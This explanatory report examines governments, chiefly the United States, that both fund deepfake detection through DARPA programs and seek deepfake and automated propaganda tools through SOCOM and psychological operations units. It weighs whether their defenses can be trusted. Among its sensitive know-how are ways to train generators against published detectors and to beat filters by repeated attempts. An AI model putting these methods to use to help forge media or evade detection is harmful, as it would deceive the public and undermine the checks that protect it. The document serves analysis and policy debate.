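# Governments that both detect and produce deepfakes, and whether their defenses can be trusted

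## Synthetic media, influence operations and the two roles of the state

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered. Governments fund software that detects fakes and publish advice about them to protect voters, soldiers and officials. Some of the same governments also want to deceive foreign audiences, and synthetic media make that cheaper. A government has a double role if it defends against synthetic media while seeking or using them to deceive. This raises the question of whether its work on deception is a good reason to distrust its defenses. The United States publishes much of its military budget and many of its purchase requests, which makes its double role easier to study than most.

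### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Much synthetic media deceives no one. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites BBC interviews that used AI to swap the speakers' faces and keep them anonymous, with captions telling viewers so. Genuine media, however, can mislead badly when taken out of context.

A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows a person or event, or shows a person who does not exist. The word dates from 2017, according to *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. In March 2022, a Ukrainian news site briefly carried a typical example, a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms.

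*Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a Brookings Institution policy brief by Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), explains the technique behind many early deepfakes, in which two programs train against each other. The generator starts from random noise and produces an image. The discriminator tries to distinguish that image from real ones, and the generator uses the result to improve its next attempt. The rounds continue until neither program improves. TREAD, a research system built at Northwestern University, applied this technique to video. It needed a 15-to-20-minute recording of a stand-in, plus a photograph and a voice recording of the target. After several hours of training, the software could show the target saying whatever the stand-in said on camera. The hardware typically cost no more than $10,000. Byman and colleagues described diffusion, a newer technique, as a further improvement,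 and they expected every state to have the capability.

### Detectors and provenance records

A detector is software that estimates whether a media item is synthetic or manipulated. It examines the item itself for traces such as irregular pixel patterns, shadows that do not match the light, or mismatched earrings. It usually produces a score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the cutoff above which an item is flagged.

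A detector's detection rate is the share of fake items that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Suppose an analyst runs a detector on 10,000 clips, of which 1,000 are fake. It flags 900 of the fakes, a detection rate of 90%, and 450 of the 9,000 genuine clips, a false alarm rate of 5%. A third of the 1,350 flagged clips are therefore genuine. If only 100 of the 10,000 clips are fake, the same detector flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. With a share *p* of fakes, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When fakes are rare, most flags are wrong unless *f* is also very small.

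Lowering a detector's cutoff for calling an item fake catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. NIST notes that false alarms can seriously damage reputations, and that some researchers therefore fix the false alarm rate first, at something like 0.01%, and report the detection rate at that setting. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show which cutoff was chosen or who chose it. Who chose it matters when the detector's user is a government with a stake in the result.

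Detectors also become less effective over time. Anyone who gets hold of a new one can use it as the discriminator to train a generator that beats it, so Byman and colleagues expect deepfake makers and detector developers to keep adapting to each other, as malware writers and security firms do.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a media item came from and how it changed. The camera, editing program or publisher attaches the record to the file with a cryptographic signature, so people can check the signature instead of inspecting the finished file for clues. Tampering with the record invalidates the signature. The leading open standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record is easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot, and forgers have no reason to attach an honest one, so a missing record proves little.

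Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a valid record does not prove the content true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. A defense ministry could stage a video and sign it. The valid signature would show that the ministry issued the file and that nobody had altered it since, but it would give almost no reassurance to a viewer who suspects the ministry of staging videos.

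### Open messaging and covert deception

An influence operation is an organized effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. People can easily confuse whether the audience knows who is behind the message with whether the message is true.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on information operations classifies an operation as overt if the government's role is known, and as covert if the government would deny its role were it exposed. This distinction does not depend on whether the content is true. A state radio station that broadcasts under its own name is overt even when it lies, while a network of invented local citizens who post only accurate news is covert because it deceives readers about the source. The primer also observes that factual information sometimes works better than deception.

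Synthetic media can falsify content, as in a forged video of a general giving an order. It can also falsify a source, as when the account of an invented commentator uses an AI-made portrait, whatever the account posts. ExecutiveGov reported that images the Pentagon creates or edits with generative AI for public affairs should cite the technology's use. A covert operation probably could not follow that rule, because an invented commentator whose portrait was labeled "AI-generated" would not persuade many people.

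In 2010, the US military began using the term military information support operations (MISO) for messaging meant to influence foreign audiences. On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a return to the older term, psychological operations (PSYOP), in the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). The order treats the two terms as interchangeable where older statutes use "MISO", which also appears in most documents from the intervening fifteen years. The definition covers planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately their behavior. It does not require the information to be false or the sponsor to be hidden.

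Traditional psychological operations use leaflets, radio broadcasts and loudspeaker messages, according to Federal News Network's *Army Nixes Psy-Ops* (2010). The methods now also include fake social media accounts, which the U.S. military used in a clandestine campaign against Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025), which cites Reuters.

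The Army supplies most of the people for psychological operations (PSYOP). According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Military Information Support Operations Workforce* (2024), it has four PSYOP groups, with the 4th and 8th on active duty and the 2nd and 7th in the Army Reserve. The 4th has five battalions, each aligned with a region of the world. The 8th has one battalion that produces and distributes material and another for rapid deployment. In fiscal 2023, the reserve groups had a quarter of the captains they needed, and the active groups were well below authorized strength while demand grew.

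Training in psychological operations has begun to include AI. *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes a new qualification course whose first 44 graduates finished in April 2026. The course has shifted from messaging large populations toward disrupting an enemy commander's decisions, and it uses AI to "help generate relevant solutions at speed". That phrase could cover anything from summarizing reports to producing fake video, so it is evidence of little more than the use of AI in the training.

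### Who does what in the US government

The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary designation since September 2025 under an executive order, according to the July 2026 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the department. Both names appear in official papers and refer to the same department.

Within the Department of Defense, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded research on detection, chiefly through two programs: Media Forensics, which ended in fiscal 2021, and Semantic Forensics, which built on it. DARPA develops methods for others to use. The National Security Agency, also part of the department, gives advice. In *Content Credentials* (2025), it joined Australian, Canadian and British agencies in recommending practices for preserving provenance records.

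US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has the largest supporting role in influence work. According to the DoD Inspector General, a 2016 Pentagon instruction makes SOCOM responsible for developing the workforce, doctrine and training for military information support operations (MISO), while the combatant commanders, such as those responsible for Europe or the Pacific, plan and conduct the operations. SOCOM also pays for a web operations center, established in 2018, where the commands' online influence teams work. The Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command Joint Military Information Support Operations Web* (2023) found that the center had no set of standards for these operations and no means of enforcing any. It recommended that the Pentagon's policy office set limits for "non-attributed" operations, which do not carry the sponsor's name.

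Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported US interest in acquiring machine learning for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas, which does not show that a working tool exists. SOCOM is also a target of deception. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a warning from a special operations leader. According to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Tucker's article, the leader was Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of SOCOM, and his headquarters had encountered AI-made hoaxes.

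Civilian agencies set standards and warn the public. NIST, in the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical guidance, and a 2020 law directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media. Before the 2024 election, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly told the public that certain fake videos were Russian work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center was responsible for coordinating the federal response to foreign propaganda until Congress let its authority lapse in December 2024. InternetUA reports that monitoring of foreign influence has also weakened elsewhere, including at the FBI and the aid agency USAID. If that is right, a larger share of the remaining defense falls to the department that also conducts influence operations.

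A government can therefore both detect and produce deepfakes without giving both jobs to one office, or even one command. DARPA's researchers may never meet anyone from a PSYOP group. Whether that separation should reassure an outsider is debatable, since both answer to the same secretary. The double role is also not limited to authoritarian states. Byman and colleagues think that democratic governments should generally be wary of deepfakes, because democracies depend on a trusted information environment, and that their security officials will have strong incentives to use deepfakes anyway.

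### Three parts of credibility

Whether the public can trust the government's deepfake defenses involves three questions: whether the tools work, whether the agency applies them equally to itself, its friends and its adversaries, and whether the public believes the results. A program can do well on one and badly on another.

People can trust a tool that does not work. NIST recounts that schools have wrongly accused students of cheating because a text detector flagged their essays. Better tools do not remove this danger. Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people rely more on a detector as it improves, so its remaining errors do more harm.

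An agency can fail to be even-handed even when all its verdicts are correct. For example, an agency with an excellent detector could announce every forgery it finds in a rival's broadcasts but stay quiet when the detector flags one from an ally or its own military. Testing the detector would not reveal this bias. The example is hypothetical, and real ones are hard to find because a verdict that an agency keeps to itself leaves little public trace. Even-handedness is also the part of an agency's credibility most directly threatened when a state both detects and produces deepfakes.

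Public belief about a video can differ from what the technical evidence supports. When the government of Gabon released a video meant to show that President Ali Bongo was in good health, his opponents called it a deepfake and later cited it as part of the justification for an attempted coup. According to the Congressional Research Service, outside experts could not determine whether the video was genuine, and one of them remarked that in some ways it did not matter. If the video was real, the episode is an instance of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A flawless detector might have settled the matter for the experts, but the president's opponents would hardly have accepted the result if his own office had operated it.

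### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence covers all three parts, and much confusion about government deepfakes comes from treating a document as proof of more than it can establish.

- Budgets and program papers record what an agency planned to fund. Purchase requests record what an office wanted to buy. Neither proves that anyone built the tool, and a finished tool may sit unused.
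- Detector tests measure the detection rate and false alarm rate on the items in the test. Detectors often do best on the generators they trained on, so performance against next year's fakes is an inference.
- Exposed operations prove use, provided the attribution holds up. Attribution is a judgment about who made an item or ran an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. The sample is skewed, because the operations that nobody caught are missing from it.
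- Historical cases in which a protective program lost trust can show that such losses happen, and sometimes how. There are too few of them to give odds.
- Surveys and experiments measure belief directly, though a participant's answer to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what the same person does in a crisis.
- Laws and review procedures establish what officials may do and who has to approve it. Compliance is a separate matter, and for secret operations outsiders can seldom check it.

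## Arguments about why a state funds both and what it risks

A government can end up making deepfakes for reasons that have little to do with bad faith. Its detection researchers need fakes to work with, its rivals already use them, and the office that would benefit from a fake rarely bears most of the damage if the public finds out. The last of these reasons explains a good deal of why governments make deepfakes. The need for research material justifies much less than it seems to.

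### Detectors need fakes, and generators can learn from detectors

Developers train most detectors on examples labeled real or fake and then test them on new ones, so they need a supply of fakes. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024), a survey of research on deepfake video, attributes detectors' lag behind generators to this need. The survey also describes how detection research shows the makers of generators which flaws to remove.

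*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a generator can gain this way. The civilian researchers, who wanted more realistic pictures, used two published detectors to score a generator's images during training and rewarded images that the detectors rated as real. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then picked the more realistic image from pairs of one generated image and one real photograph. It picked the original generator's image 13% of the time and the retrained generator's 43%, where 50% would mean no preference. The gain partly carried over to a third detector that was not used in training, whose average score for how real the images looked rose from 15 to 32 out of 100.

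*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) observes that the easier a detector is to obtain, the easier it is to beat, which gives developers a reason for secrecy. But an attacker can beat a detector without having a copy of it. Suppose a social network runs every upload through a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes. If each slightly altered version of a video has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. Altered copies of one video share many flaws, so the true number could be quite different, but software can make a great many attempts.

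Secrecy also has drawbacks. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that a secret detector still misses kinds of fake it never trained on, and that most defenders fall behind if developers share too little. They recommend a middle course, reserving the strongest detectors for a few trusted users and the most serious cases.

When a government both detects and produces deepfakes, keeping a detector secret protects it from hostile generators but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency ever uses it on its own side's media. A detector good enough to expose a rival's fakes might also expose the government's own, so its influence units have a reason to want the best detectors kept from the public. (This is an inference from incentives, not a report of something an agency did.) Leibowicz and colleagues imagine several attackers, including the technical lead of a secret military intelligence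 unit, who trains private versions of published detectors. In a state that also runs its own detection program, she could ask a colleague for the secret detector itself.

### What the research need does and doesn't justify

Detection research needs fakes, but it doesn't need a government office able to deceive people. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, collected 2.7 million fake images from 4,803 generators, nearly all of which they downloaded from a public model-sharing site. They trained detectors on images from increasing numbers of these generators while keeping the total number of images fixed. Performance improved as the number of generators grew, even on types of generator absent from the training set. The improvement came from variety, and an influence unit's in-house generator would add only one more to the 4,803. It would help catch that unit's own fakes, but an agency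 is unlikely to justify building it that way.

A harder need to meet is for fakes designed to beat current detectors. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe how their company, BitMind, gets them from an open contest that pays some participants to make fakes and others to detect them. New generators enter the contest within hours of appearing. The company compared successive versions of its detector on items from generators that an older version had never trained on. It measured the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing. Newer versions raised this from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

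BitMind was testing its own product, and the newer versions may have had the advantage of training on some of those generators. That advantage would support the case for producing fakes, because a supply of recent ones keeps a detector useful. Making fakes to fool detectors is part of the defense here, and it doesn't require deceiving an audience. The technical argument therefore supports paying for generators in a laboratory, but not using them on a foreign public. An agency that explains an operational tool by citing research needs is claiming more than the research requires.

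### TREAD, a generator from a lab that also runs a detector

Northwestern University's TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with AI Deepfakes), which makes a target appear to speak a stand-in's words, shows how close a research generator can come to an operational one. V.S. Subrahmanian built it with two students, Chongyang Gao and Alex Feng, according to the Northwestern Buffett Institute's *The Rise of AI and Deepfake Technology*. Subrahmanian leads the Northwestern Security and AI Lab (NSAIL), which opened in October 2022.

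The university has described the project's purpose in two ways. Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake Challenges Will Only Grow* (2023) presents TREAD as a way for researchers to understand deepfakes by making convincing ones. NSAIL's *Terrorism Reduction with AI Deepfakes* (2022), the lab's own information sheet, places it among systems for "countering terrorist groups". The stand-in is typically someone who works for a security agency. In the "operational use" phase, which follows a training phase, that person records whatever the agency would like the terrorist to say.

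The sheet outlines a strategy against Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The lab's earlier research had found that the group carries out almost no attacks while its members are quarreling, so a security agency might circulate fake videos of members criticizing one another. That finding is a correlation, and a quarrel started by a forgery might not have the same effect as a real one. The quarrel might also end quickly once the supposed speaker denied making the remarks.

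NSAIL stopped short of producing a usable weapon. Its published samples show dead men, including the Islamic State's Abu Mohammed al-Adnani. Because the videos were only for demonstration, the lab left inconsistencies in their metadata (embedded details such as camera type and location), but it also said such details are easy to fake. It took no position on what governments should do with TREAD, beyond ruling out illegal or immoral uses. It recommended that governments use deepfakes sparingly and publish their process for deciding when to use them.

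Byman and colleagues explain that TREAD's builders assembled it from public, open-source code. Its stated uses are demonstration and counterterrorism, so it is a poor example of researchers building a generator to supply training data for their detector. It is a better example of how little separates demonstrating a deepfake from using one in an operation. Both would use the same software, and the difference would lie in a few edits to the file and in who received it.

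The lab has since taken on defensive work too. *GODDS* (Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) describes its detection service, which opened to journalists in July 2024. Several detectors score each item (20 in the paper's audio example), the system gathers background on the person depicted, and a human analyst writes the report. Some detectors are public algorithms, and others use the lab's own techniques. More than 50 journalists from a dozen countries had used the service, and the lab reported that all feedback was positive.

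Those journalists were apparently willing to accept verdicts on fakes from a lab that also makes them. That is mildly encouraging for combining detection and production, but a university that publishes and labels its fakes is in a very different position from a ministry that hides them. Only accredited journalists can open an account. Postiglione and colleagues attribute this limit to legal reasons, but it would also make it harder for forgers to practice against the service.

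### The argument from rivalry

States also justify funding both detection and production by pointing to each other. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Biddle that China and Russia already run large AI-enabled influence efforts and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejected that framing in the same article. She called offensive and defensive uses "two sides of the same coin" and said the US would be able to use the technology exactly as its adversaries do.

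Marcellino is probably right about volume, since human analysts can't read and answer a million automated posts. But software can also map networks of fake accounts at scale, or draft rebuttals for an embassy to post under its own name, without deceiving anyone. His argument would support covert responses only if open ones fail where disguised ones succeed. Brett Benson, a political scientist, and Brett Goldstein, a former Defense Department official, looked at much the same threat in a *New York Times* essay on the Chinese company GoLaxy. They proposed, as Biddle describes it, mapping and countering foreign AI propaganda, whereas a purchase request from US Special Operations Command sought tools closer to the reported Chinese ones.

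Khlaaf's claim about capability is well supported, because a language model that drafts signed rebuttals can draft posts for invented citizens just as well. Whether officials use it that way depends on rules and supervision, and her argument doesn't show that those would fail. It does mean that outsiders can't tell from the purchase of a system how the buyer intends to use it.

It is also unclear how much a state gains by matching its rivals. Biddle cites a May 2024 OpenAI report that Iranian, Chinese and Russian actors had used the company's tools for covert campaigns, none of them particularly successful. He also cites a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* in which Americans found text from language models nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda. Both findings can be true, because persuading someone who has agreed to read a text is easier than winning a stranger's attention online. Emerson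 Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told Biddle in 2025 that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". Models have improved a great deal since then, so that may no longer be true.

Even if a foreign deepfake campaign is effective, imitating it wouldn't be useful. A forged video of a Russian general doesn't debunk a forged video of a Ukrainian president. Byman and colleagues argue that democracies should refrain from deepfake propaganda even when adversaries use it, because responding in kind would harm societies whose citizens are used to reliable information more than it would harm others. This is plausible, but they assert it without measuring it.

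Subrahmanian, who co-wrote that brief, has made a more modest argument based on rivalry. In the podcast discussion *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), he suggested that it may be wise to keep deepfakes for cautious use unless all adversaries agree to give them up. This avoids routine deception, but a state must build the capability before it can hold it in reserve. It therefore becomes a producer as well as a detector of deepfakes, and takes on any suspicion that brings, before it has deceived anyone.

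### Who benefits and who pays

A fake that is bad for the government as a whole can still look attractive to the office that proposes it, because the office bears only part of the loss if the fake is exposed. Suppose an operation has benefit *B* and probability *q* of exposure, which would cause a loss of credibility *L* to the whole government, and a share *s* of that loss would fall on the office. The government gains only if *B* > *qL*, but the office acts if *B* > *qsL*.

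With illustrative values of *B* = 10, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 40 and *s* = 0.1, the unit weighs a benefit of 10 against an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 and goes ahead. The state as a whole faces an expected cost of 0.5 × 40 = 20, so it loses 10 on average.

The state should want the operation only if *q*, the chance of exposure, is below *B*/*L*, which is 25%. The unit's limit is *B*/(*sL*), which is 2.5. Since no probability exceeds 1, the unit would act even if it were certain of exposure, and warning it that fakes usually come out would not change its decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the unit would no longer benefit from the operation if *s*, its share of the damage, rose to 0.5.

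Lostri and colleagues offer reasons to think *s* is small, but they don't measure it. Subrahmanian said that officials usually focus on their mission, and he worried most about those who had 24 or 48 hours to accomplish something. Daniel Byman, a Georgetown University professor, had tried to work out which agency is responsible for the integrity of the American information space. The intelligence agencies know the adversary and the Justice Department knows the law, but he was not sure whom to turn to for public faith in government.

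Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, warn that if a deepfake meant to discredit a foreign dictator leaks, people may trust the government less when it asks them to get vaccinated. Health officials would then have to deal with distrust caused by a decision they had no part in. Staff who run a government's deepfake detection would have the same problem, and it would be worse for them because their whole job is to judge what is fake.

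Some of the factors the model leaves out make the problem worse. Lostri and colleagues discuss the possibility that someone reveals a successful operation to brag or to win a bigger budget. For a unit that does this, exposure is a benefit, so *s* is negative. Delay also matters, because an official who has changed jobs by the time a fake is exposed may face no consequences.

*L* probably also shrinks with each scandal, because a government that few people believe has less credibility left to lose. Under this model, a distrusted government should therefore be more willing to use deepfakes than a trusted one. However, a commander whose operation becomes a scandal may lose their career, which would make *s* larger than 0.1. The model also uses the unit's estimate of *B* without adjusting it, although people who propose operations tend to expect them to work.

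As a remedy, Byman and his co-authors propose a review by several agencies, based on the one for secret software flaws. In the model's terms, the review would include the people who bear the rest of *L* in the decision.

### Whether a democracy should use deepfakes at all

In their 2024 essay, Byman and colleagues argue against government use of deepfakes, with rare exceptions. Their main reason is that a lie told today can discredit true statements later. An adversary caught doing something terrible could also dismiss the evidence as an American fake, whether or not it was. In a longer report, *Government Use of Deepfakes*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian ask officials to weigh seven things: whether the fake would work, who would see it, whom it would harm, whether it is legal, whom it depicts, what it is for, and whether anyone could trace it.

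Lostri and colleagues put hypothetical hard cases to leaders in several fields, including one case in which a genocide seemed imminent. One interviewee more or less opposed deepfakes in all circumstances, and the others would not rule them out in advance. Nearly everyone accepted the least disputed use, in which a company fills its own network with fake designs so that a thief who steals 100 versions can't tell which one is real.

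The company example suggests that most of the interviewees did not object to falsehood itself. The fake designs depict no one and reach only thieves. The objection grows as a fake reaches more people and depicts someone more important. Even the genocide case is weaker than it looks, because Byman thought publicizing the truth might work better with some audiences than inventing evidence. He also saw merit in reconstructions of real atrocities if the government labeled them as artificial. Labeling avoids deception, but he conceded that even a little fabricated footage could help a regime discredit the real footage that local people had risked their lives to record.

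Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who teaches at the Naval War College, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the military should tell the truth in situations short of armed conflict, because the risk of adding to "information chaos" outweighs any benefit of using deepfakes. In war, he thinks the US must not give up the chance to develop deepfakes for tactical and operational deception, because they might protect troops and save lives.

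He sorts deepfakes by whether the person depicted is living or dead and whether that person consented, with a separate category for invented people and events. The scheme is useful because consent removes one of the usual objections. A commander could agree to fake videos that place him in several locations at once. A national leader could agree in advance to fake videos that would show him alive if he were killed.

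But some of Tramazzo's examples don't fit the line he draws very well, because armed conflict describes the legal situation between the parties, not who watches a video. The deepfake of a dead leader who continues to comment on the war would deceive the leader's own citizens along with the enemy. Fake videos of jihadist leaders, which Tramazzo suggests might discourage new recruits, would have to reach young people online, many of them civilians in countries at peace.

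### Whether battlefield fakes stay on the battlefield

The case for wartime use is strongest when only the enemy sees the fake. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official now at Georgetown, told Biddle that he would not be very concerned if foreign soldiers expected a helicopter raid on Wednesday morning when the real one was coming by boat on Tuesday night. Armies have always tried to mislead their enemies this way, and the false information stops mattering within days.

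How such a fake is delivered mostly determines whether it stays contained. In the podcast with Lostri and colleagues, Byman considered false intelligence that leads Vladimir Putin to doubt one of his generals. Planting it would take precise knowledge of what Putin's services read and believe. But once it was planted, Putin, like the state behind it, would have reasons to keep it secret, since no leader wants it known that his generals are disloyal.

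A fake that has to reach thousands of soldiers must spread publicly. The forged surrender message attributed to President Zelensky appeared only briefly on a Ukrainian news site, but Byman and colleagues recount that it spread through the social networks VKontakte and Telegram and that media around the world reported on it. Ukraine had warned of exactly such a forgery and disowned it at once. The case shows how far a public fake can travel even when it fails, but it is little help in judging planted intelligence, which is not posted publicly.

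American law and Pentagon policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans, but Biddle notes that the internet makes it hard to keep foreign and domestic audiences apart. Byman also said on the podcast that Americans may see a fake the day after its targets do. Soldiers who learn from false orders that a commander's video may be forged can also hesitate over a genuine one, including soldiers on the side that issued the fakes.

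### How likely exposure is

Critics of government deepfakes generally assume that the truth will come out, and Byman and colleagues say in their essay that it usually will. News organizations such as AFP and *USA Today* have fact-checking teams, agencies leak their successes, and later detectors may catch what current ones miss. Because a fake stays on the record while detection improves, a state that produces deepfakes and also funds detectors raises the chance that someone will one day expose its old operations.

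Exposure may be less likely than that. Subrahmanian told Lostri and colleagues that in his lab's experiments existing technology was not very good at telling whether an item was a deepfake, and he expected some cases to remain undecidable. For exposure to damage the state, someone must also trace the item to the government after recognizing it as fake. If each step had a 50% chance, *q* would be 25%, the break-even point for the state in the example above. US Central Command's network of fake accounts became an embarrassment in 2022, but known cases like this can't establish how likely exposure is, because nobody outside government can count the operations that stayed hidden.

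Whether a campaign is exposed probably depends more on its scale than on any general rule. If, again for illustration, each item has an independent 2% chance of being traced, a single planted video is fairly safe, but a campaign of 100 items has an 87% chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.98^100), and one item can lead investigators to the rest. So "usually exposed" may be right for the automated mass messaging that the rivalry argument supports, but wrong for Lohn's helicopter raid.

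A government can also be blamed for deepfakes it didn't make. Daniel Linna, a Northwestern law lecturer and co-author of the report, described a hypothetical case in which a private American targets China with a deepfake and China holds the US government responsible. The government's denial would be harder to believe if it had publicly asked companies to sell it deepfake tools, so it may lose some credibility even if it never runs a deepfake operation.

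## What US budgets, program papers and purchase requests show

The US government has publicly asked companies to help it make deepfakes. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) added them to a list of wanted technologies in October 2022, and requests for invented people and automated propaganda followed in 2024 and 2025. During much of that time DARPA, which is also part of the Defense Department, was paying universities and companies to detect such material. DARPA's work is well documented, with published plans, named teams and budget figures. SOCOM's requests show what the command wanted, but not what it received.

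### An early program that combined detection and counter-messaging

Six years before the word "deepfake" appeared, DARPA started a program to detect influence campaigns on social media and respond to them. The call for proposals, *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011), set four goals for researchers: track how ideas and deceptive messages spread, recognize organized persuasion campaigns, identify the participants and measure the effects, and answer hostile operations with counter-messages.

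DARPA illustrated its aim with an incident in which rumors about someone's whereabouts spread online and people called for others to storm the place. Authorities who happened to be watching put out messages that dispelled the rumors and prevented an attack. DARPA wanted tools that would make this kind of intervention depend less on luck.

The call listed automated content generation and bots among the technologies relevant to counter-messaging, so DARPA was apparently considering software that writes and posts replies. *SMISC*, a later summary on DARPA's website, describes countering deception "with truthful information" and mentions bots only as something for researchers to study. The two descriptions are compatible, because a bot can post truthful information. But the original goal didn't require truthfulness, and neither version required the military to put its name on the replies.

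DARPA planned to test the tools on volunteers, for example in a closed social network of 2,000 to 5,000 members. A "red team" playing the adversary would run influence operations inside the network while the researchers tried to spot them. DARPA did not let a single proposal cover both building and testing the algorithms.

The call offered about $42 million for basic research over roughly three years. *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, by Waltzman, who created and managed the program, puts the total at about $50 million after four years. It also reports that the researchers published more than 200 papers and that the program supported no classified work. SMISC combined detection and counter-messaging as research goals. Because its work was open, it is unlikely to have been a cover for a secret propaganda system, although a covert unit could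 read the published papers too.

### Media Forensics and the search for altered images

DARPA's first program on manipulated images and video began in 2016 and had no counter-messaging goal. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), went out on September 29, 2015. DARPA's *MediFor*, the agency's page on the program, explains that US agencies had long been able to rely on imagery from their own collection systems. Then phones and cheap cameras made pictures from strangers common, and even unskilled people could alter a picture in ways that were hard to detect.

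Existing forensic tools each did only part of the job. DARPA wanted one platform that would detect a manipulation automatically, explain how it was made and assess the item's overall integrity, so that an official could decide whether to use the item. PAR Government Systems, a company in Rome, New York, received an early contract. It was worth $7.2 million and covered software and hardware for the program, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Par Government Systems to help DARPA authenticate intelligence images and video* (2016).

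The program thus started as a way to help officials check doubtful pictures, rather than to help voters check doubtful clips. This matters for credibility because an analyst who uses a detector every day can learn where it goes wrong, while a member of the public who hears only the result has to trust whoever ran it.

The Congressional Research Service describes three levels at which MediFor looked for inconsistencies. Digital integrity concerns the pixels, which may have a different noise pattern where someone has pasted in an object. Physical integrity concerns the laws of physics, which are violated if two people standing side by side in sunlight cast shadows in different directions. Semantic integrity concerns whether an image agrees with other information. A photograph of a dry street conflicts with weather records, for example, if its caption gives a day when weather stations recorded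 heavy rain.

### Semantic Forensics and errors of meaning

The successor program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024 and focused mainly on detecting errors of meaning. DARPA's program page, *SemaFor*, gives two reasons. A forger with slightly more data or computing power can often fool a detector that relies on statistical fingerprints. Generators that learn only from data also make semantic errors, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. DARPA saw this as an advantage for defenders, who need to find only one or a few mistakes, while a forger has to get every detail right.

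That advantage is real when generators often make mistakes, but it nearly disappears as they improve. Suppose a fake news story contains 20 details that software can check, and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Then 36% of the fakes would contain no errors (0.95^20). At 99% accuracy per detail, 82% would contain no errors, and at 99.9%, 98% would.

Genuine material can also contain inconsistencies, such as a person wearing mismatched earrings. If each of the 20 checks wrongly flags 1% of genuine items, about 18% of genuine items will be flagged at least once. A semantic detector therefore has to weigh inconsistencies against one another rather than flag every item that contains one, and much of SemaFor's design dealt with how to do that.

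In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, program manager Turek (2019) used an invented news story to show the software's intended steps. The text describes a "vast, violent group" protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day. In the recording, a speaker welcomes people on a beautiful spring day and the crowd cheers. The software would first break each part of the story into claims and compare them. The parts match on the protest but conflict on the violence and the weather.

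The software would then check the story's claimed origin, a step DARPA called attribution. In this example, the byline belongs to a technology reporter who doesn't cover protests, the vocabulary suggests a different author, and the news agency normally uses images differently. In the last step, characterization, the software would assess whether someone had falsified the story with malicious intent. It would classify this story as malicious because its parts conflict in several places, nothing supports the word "violent", and the story falsely claims a credible source.

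Turek defined malicious intent as falsifying media to create a negative real-world reaction, for example by making a story more polarizing and more likely to spread. The definition doesn't depend on who made the fake, so an American forgery could meet it. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a reaction is negative. If a forged video turned soldiers against their commander, the forger and the soldiers' government would disagree about that. DARPA's fiscal 2025 budget request, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, is less neutral and gives the aim as understanding and deterring "adversary media falsification". An agency could still use software built to the neutral definition to examine only its adversaries' media.

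### The teams that supplied the fakes

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas, and DARPA (2021) named the teams. Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley led the work on algorithms for detection, attribution and characterization. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories had to combine the algorithms' scores into a single score, explain the evidence to an analyst and build a prototype. PAR Government Systems ran the evaluations, which Turek had planned to hold every eight months.

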